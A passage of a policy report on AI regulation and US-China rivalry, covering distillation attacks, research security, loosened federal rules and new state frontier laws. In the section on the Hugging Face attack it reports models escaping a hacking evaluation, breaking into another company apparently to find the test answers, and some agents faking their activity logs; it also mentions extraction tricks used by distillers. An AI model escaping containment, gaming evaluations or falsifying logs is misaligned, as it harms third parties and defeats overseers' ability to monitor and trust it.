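A rival can also learn from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba.

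Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. American companies also distill models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American developer Thinking Machines used a Chinese model to generate early training data. The American complaint is therefore about scale and deception. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, according to Defense One (2026). By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

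Sources disagree about how much China gains this way. One US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several, including better engineering and data. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that distillation mainly helps with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, still takes a great deal of computing power. If Chan is right, distillation can only partly make up for a lack of chips, and it is much less useful than stolen weights would be.

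The US government has so far responded with warnings and plans. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation in a memorandum to federal agencies, NSTM-4. The Office promised to share information with American developers, help them develop defences and "explore" ways to hold the culprits accountable. It also presented distillation as a safety problem, warning that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols" from their copies, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

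A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out how the bill would work:

1. Within 180 days, the government would have to identify the foreign entities that copy American models this way and those that supply them with fraudulent accounts.
2. It would publish a list of the offenders and report to Congress.
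3. A committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List.
4. The president could also freeze their assets, but would not have to.

Chinese companies would bear the penalties, but American cloud companies would have to screen customers more carefully, and some American firms have built products on models from companies that might be listed. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions and Entity List designations in July, but three months later the government had not listed any Chinese model developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

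The developers' own defences have had more visible effects. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a trick that helps to extract a model's reasoning. Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model partly because such safeguards had improved, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But developers cannot easily stop Chinese companies from buying records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Just Security notes that American developers have also limited what they tell each other about attacks because they fear breaking antitrust law. Clearer guidance from the government could ease that fear.

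### Chinese models in government

Governments have moved faster against the use of Chinese models on their own computers. Several US states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in early 2025. The 2026 defence act then required the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems. According to MeriTalk, a bill introduced in October 2026, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices in general and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Agencies and their suppliers would have to find replacements, but private companies could keep using the models.

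### Universities, data and investment

Research security rules limit foreign access to work that has not yet become a product. Most of them cover science in general, and the main American one is older than the current contest over AI. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, required funding agencies to make researchers disclose foreign jobs, grants and membership of foreign talent programmes. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run a security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel and staff training.

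Congress has added conditions to federal research funding. Since the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, researchers who belong to what the law calls a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" cannot work on federally funded projects. The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research institutions, estimated in 2022 that the disclosure rules would cost a larger university more than $400,000 in the first year. Stanford agreed to pay $1.9 million in 2023, and the Cleveland Clinic $7.6 million in 2024, to settle government claims over undisclosed foreign funding. Neither case was specifically about AI.

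Visa policy has been less steady. A May 2020 proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, its policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas within months, and President Biden kept the proclamation. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Within weeks Trump said Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade deal, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. As with the H20 chip, the administration announced a restriction and then bargained over it. This uncertainty mainly hurts the students and the universities that depend on their fees and research.

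The Justice Department's data rule, in force since April 2025, restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and five other countries. For example, an American company may not sell a Chinese AI developer the health records of more than 10,000 people, even if it has removed the names. If it hires a contractor in China who can see such data, it must follow federal security requirements. Companies therefore have to find out what data they hold and who can access it. The department largely held off enforcement until July 2025 for companies that were trying in good faith to comply, and the audit and record-keeping duties began that October.

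American investors face a similar restriction. Under a Treasury rule in force since January 2025, they may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system for military use or mass surveillance, or any AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must report investments in some less powerful systems. Investors have to pay for background checks and give up some deals, and Chinese start-ups get less funding. The Treasury reportedly questioned the venture capital firm Benchmark in 2025 about its investment in Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins. Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in the 2026 defence act and extended it to more countries and technologies, although the Treasury first has to write new regulations.

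Britain and the EU mix binding rules with advice. The UK requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects to obtain security clearance before they apply for a visa. Buyers of certain stakes in British AI companies must notify the government, and a deal that needs approval is void without it. The government used the same law in 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The EU's main research-security text, adopted in May 2024, is a recommendation that does not bind member states or universities. The European Commission has also asked member states to review their companies' investments in foreign AI, but it has not banned any.

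### Rules for dealing with foreigners

Rules on foreigners have tightened more than demands on domestic laboratories. Domestic developers now receive more security advice than in 2022, are subject to a disclosure law in California, and may face stricter terms in Pentagon contracts. Chinese companies have lost legal access to chips, capital and data.

Washington's rules also impose real compliance costs on American universities, investors and data companies, but most of these rules apply only when a foreign partner, customer or employee is involved. American developers still largely decide for themselves how well to protect their model weights.

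Voluntary security is likely to stop short of the level needed to keep out a state. The argument for leaving it to developers is that they know their own systems best and already have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights. But a company's losses from theft may be much smaller than the country's, and SL4 and SL5 would slow its researchers while its competitors carried on as before. 80,000 Hours thinks Congress could find a bipartisan majority for requiring developers to fix their security before they train more powerful models. For now, no general federal rule requires a frontier developer to reach even SL3, although American investors can break federal law by backing certain Chinese start-ups.

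## Which safety and consumer rules have been loosened?

Most of the safety rules that governments have loosened since January 2025 had not yet taken effect. Some were proposals, and others were laws with later start dates. The main exceptions are a US requirement to report safety tests, which the government had used once, and an order against one American company. Two governments also renamed their AI testing bodies.

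| Measure | What happened | Had it bound anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to report safety tests | Repealed, January 2025 | Yes, through one mandatory survey |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed CAISI, June 2025 | No, testing was voluntary |
| Federal action against AI tools open to misuse | One order repealed in December 2025, narrower enforcement since | Yes, one company |
| US state AI laws in general | Federal attempts to override them, none successful so far | Yes, and many still do |
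| Colorado's AI Act | Delayed, then replaced, May 2026 | No |
| EU AI liability directive | Withdrawn, 2025 | No, it was a proposal |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Renamed, February 2025 | No, testing was voluntary |
| UK frontier AI bill | Promised in 2024, still missing | No |

### Reporting safety tests to the government

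Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information about general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. According to the Federal Register (2024), developers had to report how they trained such models, who held the weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which examiners try to make a model do something dangerous. Examiners tested, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find flaws in software or copy itself.

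The department relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry to support national defence. On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed quarterly reports, but AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the proposal as unfinished in November. The duty therefore bound developers for only one round of answers.

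Developers also had to disclose their test results but did not have to meet a standard. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser at the time, said that regulators wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public", according to Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024). But a developer whose model did badly could report the result and release the model anyway.

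President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which told officials to find and undo agency actions taken under the old order that stood in the way of American AI "dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He did not replace the reporting duty, but in June 2026 he asked developers for voluntary early access to some models, which CIO Dive calls "a striking about-face".

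The official reason for the repeal was the burden on American companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) criticizes requirements that would "threaten American technological leadership", but does not mention China. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to the Internet Governance Project. When a reporter asked Trump whether the Chinese model DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called it "a very good development". The phrase "American technological leadership" implies that someone else might lead, but officials were not yet justifying the repeal by pointing to a Chinese threat.

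The repeal also weakened security, because the government would have learned from the reports how well developers protected their weights from foreign spies. An administration that only wanted to loosen safety rules could have kept the questions about weights.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute tested models with the developers' consent and could not block a release. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

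CAISI kept the voluntary testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to examine "adversary" AI systems for hidden backdoors, track international competition and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". His list of tasks does not include privacy or discrimination.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Both views fit Lutnick's statement, because most of the tests that survived were related to national security.

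CAISI has since become weaker in practice. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, describes CAISI as having no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director, hired in April, lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. By August CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why.

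By October CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to its own staff because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. Critics quoted by La Nación fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. The end of public reporting matters more than either name change, because developers never had to obey CAISI but the public could at least read its findings.

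### The Federal Trade Commission and Rytr

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of helping users produce fake reviews. Gordon (2026) explains in *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action* that the tool could write reviews that had nothing to do with the user's experience. Rytr settled, and the FTC banned it from offering any AI service for writing reviews or testimonials.

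The ban lasted about a year. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden" AI innovation. The two remaining commissioners set aside the Rytr order on 22 December (Bensur 2026, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*). They found that the original complaint had shown no violation of the law and that the order held back innovation.

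The FTC's head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had made a similar argument when he voted against the settlement in September 2024, before Trump returned to office. Neither argument depended on competition with China, but rivalry did influence the plan that prompted the review. The plan's preamble quotes Trump's warning that "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*.

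The retreat is limited. Krawiec (2026) writes in *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* that the FTC acts less often against what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about them. In August 2026, for example, the FTC (2026) made Cox Media Group and two other firms pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service based on "active listening". The FTC also warned ten companies about possible violations of its rule on deceptive reviews in the same week that it released Rytr, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (December 22* (2025). It may still punish a business that posts fake reviews, but it is less likely to act against the company that sold the business the writing tool.

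### The campaign against state laws

Much of the protection for American consumers comes from state laws, which the administration and its allies have tried to displace through federal pre-emption:

- **Summer 2025.** Senator Ted Cruz proposed that the budget bill should bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years or cost them federal funding. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.
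- **December 2025.** After a second attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify objectionable laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them.
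- **March 2026.** The White House asked Congress to forbid states to regulate AI development. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and the safety of children.
- **July 2026.** The FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

None of this had removed a state law by December 2026. A president can sue states and withhold some money, but cannot cancel their laws. Butler (2025), who opposes pre-emption, makes this point in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who welcomed the White House's March proposal, also says that the authority lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The administration was also slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up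 its task force in January, but the Commerce Department's list of objectionable laws, due within 90 days, was still missing in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

Officials have linked the pre-emption of state AI rules to rivalry with China more directly than they have any other loosening. In November 2025 Trump warned on social media that China would easily catch up with the United States unless one federal standard replaced the states' rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the states' rules "threaten to stifle innovation and jeopardize America’s lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

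But the race with China is an argument for uniform rules, which need not be weak. A strict national law would also spare companies from following 50 different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued for uniformity without mentioning China. He pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

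State AI laws have support in both parties. Texas, a Republican state, requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A law professor told WTOP that a federal law based on the White House's proposal could override parts of the Texas law (*White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

Congress has considered pre-empting state AI laws in exchange for stricter federal rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

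The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. Trahan is now rewriting a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. This would raise protection in many states instead of lowering it. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Colorado weakens its own law

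Colorado loosened its 2024 AI Act, although the federal government could not force it to. The act covered AI tools that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. It would have required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the effects of their tools every year and run a risk-management programme.

Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the state's AI act from February to June 2026. In May, before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027.

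Under the 2024 act, a bank that used software to score loan applicants would have had to check regularly whether the software discriminated. Under the new law, the bank must tell applicants that software is involved. If the bank turns someone down, it must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the applicant can ask the bank to correct wrong data and to have the decision reviewed by a person who can overrule the software. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

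The new law helps people contest a decision after it has gone against them, but does less to prevent bad decisions. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies. The new law is stricter than the one it replaced in a few respects, since it has no exemption for small businesses and cancels contract terms that protect a company from liability for its own discrimination.

The push for this change began in Colorado. Polis asked lawmakers to revisit the act when he signed it in 2024, and he convened the working group that drafted the replacement in October 2025, two months before Trump's order. The main complaint in Colorado was that the act went too far and cost businesses too much, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the old act, which may have added pressure, although no court had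 ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of controls:

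1. The company monitors its models during training and use, for example for help with chemical weapons or attempts to hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord has no legal force. The companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies used the firmer "will" only to promise regular meetings about standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its "self-policing". By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

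The accord is a poor substitute for the 2023 reporting duty, which let the government demand test results. Under the accord, the auditor and internal team report to the company's own board. The accord did not repeal anything, though, and a company that adopted all four layers would do more than federal law requires.

Anthropic had already loosened a voluntary safety pledge in February 2026. It had promised to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition clearly weakened this commitment, though the competitor could just as well be American as Chinese.

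### The European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI liability directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about risky systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025, the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Its official reason was that it did not expect lawmakers to agree on the directive, not foreign competition. A separate directive on defective products, which applies from December 2026, also covers software. It lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property or lost data, but not for losing a job offer because of a biased program.

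The EU has delayed more important duties under its AI Act. These apply to high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, lending and policing as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. Developers will have to manage the risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible.

The first of these duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

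The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready. It also presented the change as a way to make European business more competitive, a concern about competition from the United States as well as China. The lack of standards justifies some delay, but people who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for protection. The duties remain law, unlike those that Colorado removed.

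The same Omnibus adds bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on certain intimate imagery. The bans take effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

### The United Kingdom

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. As in the United States, testing was voluntary before and after the change. The new name signals a narrower view of which harms matter, but the institute still has far more money for testing than CAISI, its American counterpart.

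The lack of a frontier AI bill is more significant. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government's AI update of September 2026 still did not list such a bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. If so, rivalry with China influenced the delay at most indirectly, through its effect on US policy.

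## Which safety rules tightened despite the rivalry?

Several governments passed or began to enforce new safety rules between 2024 and 2026, even as the US federal government and the EU weakened or delayed others. California, New York and Illinois passed the first American safety laws for frontier developers. Congress acted against AI-generated intimate images, the European Commission gained powers over general-purpose models, and South Korea brought a broad AI law into force.

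### Frontier laws in three states

California's law, SB 53, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for dangerous models, and would have clarified liability for harm. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it and asked experts to develop something more workable. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

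SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a developer to:

1. publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
2. publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators;
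3. send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
4. report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The law protects employees who report such dangers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

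Under SB 53, developers write their own frameworks and may change them, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its own published rules.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped annual audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

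New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its obligations, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. The penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Some duties start on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains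 that the audit and framework requirements start a year later.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together set a de facto national standard because developers offer the same frontier models across the country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

### The Hugging Face attack

SB 53 failed to produce a report in its first serious test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal evaluation of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the evaluation's answers. A state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned about the attack from the two companies.

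Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. One category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, and some of its agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI therefore arguably had to report the attack, but the state read its law more narrowly.

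The public would have learned little even from an incident report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any developer was complying with the law.

The attack led California to consider stricter rules. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a kill switch and outside evaluators, which he had rejected two years earlier. The recommendations, released in November, include compulsory independent testing, state power to order emergency shutdowns, and caps on AI systems that design their own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). None of the recommendations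 is law yet.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead, suing OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that he wants a court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and seeks $2,500 per violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Bonta of singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. If Bonta wins, the state will have had more power to respond to the attack under general law than under its frontier AI law.

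### Auditors, chatbots and employers

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. The governor's expert panel had recommended independent assessments, and that week's warnings about advanced AI made the idea more urgent, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

McNerney's SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI systems, starting in January 2027. AB 1405 requires California to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not sell audits that the law covers. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

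Safety rules for chatbots have tightened. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, after the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Since January 2026, the law has required operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, to maintain procedures for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user that the chatbot is a machine. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

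SB 1119 followed in September 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Operators will have to assess risks to children and, in some cases, notify parents if a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). They will also have to undergo independent child-safety audits. The law had not taken effect by early October.

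California also passed SB 947, which prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Trade unions sponsored the bill and the state's main business lobby led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Colorado had weakened its protections for job applicants four months earlier.

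### Congress, Europe and South Korea

The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Teenage girls whose classmates had circulated fake nude pictures of them campaigned for it. President Trump signed the law in May 2025, and the criminal ban took effect immediately. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can penalise those that do not.

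Senator Ted Cruz, one of the law's main sponsors, also tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, so his support for this safety rule evidently did not extend to others.

In Europe, the release of ChatGPT led lawmakers to add general-purpose models to the draft AI Act. Developers have had to document new models since August 2025. Those with the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

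On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, which the Digital Omnibus had not postponed. It can demand information, examine a model, restrict its sale or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has started with requests for information, the mildest of these powers, but it can also fine a developer for a misleading answer.

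South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Legislators had combined 19 bills into a law meant to promote both the industry and public trust. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, label its output, and manage the risks of systems used in areas such as health care and lending. Extra safety duties apply to the largest models. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

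### Are these laws too weak to count?

One objection is that the laws mostly require companies to publish documents they were already writing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as lighter than SB 1047, with requirements that companies can fill in as they develop best practices. Wiener himself now says SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

But a weak law can still be stricter than what came before it. In early 2024, the main safety duty specific to frontier developers under American law was to answer the Commerce Department's survey about their models and tests. Fraud and product liability law also applied to them, and still does. No state had a frontier AI law, and the EU's AI Act was not yet in force.

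At the end of 2026, a large developer no longer has to give the federal government those answers. But California requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, report some incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. If it runs a companion chatbot, it needs procedures for users at risk of suicide. To sell its most powerful models in Europe, it must test them, reduce serious risks, and answer the Commission's questions. New York's law and the first Illinois duties take effect on January 1, 2027.

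The law requires more of large developers than it did in early 2024. But the US government lost access to safety test results, and California mostly receives summaries. No American law requires a frontier developer to show the government that a model is safe before selling it, and federal testing remains voluntary.

### What do the tightened rules share?

To help explain why these rules tightened, a feature they share must be absent from the rules that governments weakened. None of five plausible features meets this condition.

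| Feature | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost to developers | SB 53, which built on existing practice | EU testing duties cost more; the repealed US survey was cheap |
| Disclosure instead of permission | State frontier laws | The repealed US survey also required only disclosure |
| Children or other visible victims | Chatbot laws, Take It Down Act | State frontier laws came before the Hugging Face attack |
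| Industry support | SB 1119, which OpenAI backed | Trade groups opposed SB 53 and SB 813 |
| Passage by a body without responsibility for foreign policy | State laws | Congress passed the Take It Down Act; Colorado weakened its own law |

Legislators made SB 53 cheaper so that it would pass, which partly explains its content. Even so, the technology association Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to spend "significant time and resources" on hypothetical risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Illinois then added annual audits, which California had rejected.

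Many of the new rules also require more than disclosure. Platforms must remove images, chatbot operators must follow suicide procedures, and Californian employers may not leave dismissals to software. None of these rules requires government permission to release a model, and neither did the federal survey or Colorado's original act, so the absence of that requirement does not explain why only some rules tightened.

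Industry support is hard to measure because companies and their trade associations often disagree, and companies change their minds. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. It cautiously welcomed SB 53 as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). After the Hugging Face attack, it called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Industry support therefore depends at least partly on events and on the alternatives available.

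Easily identified victims and lawmakers who do not conduct foreign policy explain more of these rules together than either does alone. The federal Take It Down Act passed because the victims it protects were easy to identify and few politicians wanted to oppose them. Broader rules against catastrophic risk passed in states, which do not conduct foreign policy and face less pressure to justify their laws in terms of China. Neither feature explains the rules in South Korea, whose national government wants the country to become a leading AI power, or in the EU, which negotiates trade with both Washington and Beijing.

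Some of the new rules may not last. Illinois's audits will not start until 2028, and legislators could still delay or replace them, as Colorado's legislators did with that state's AI act.

### Voters and the new Congress

Public opinion makes such a retreat politically risky. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to 80,000 Hours, which does not name the pollster. Almost 80% of Republicans agree. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

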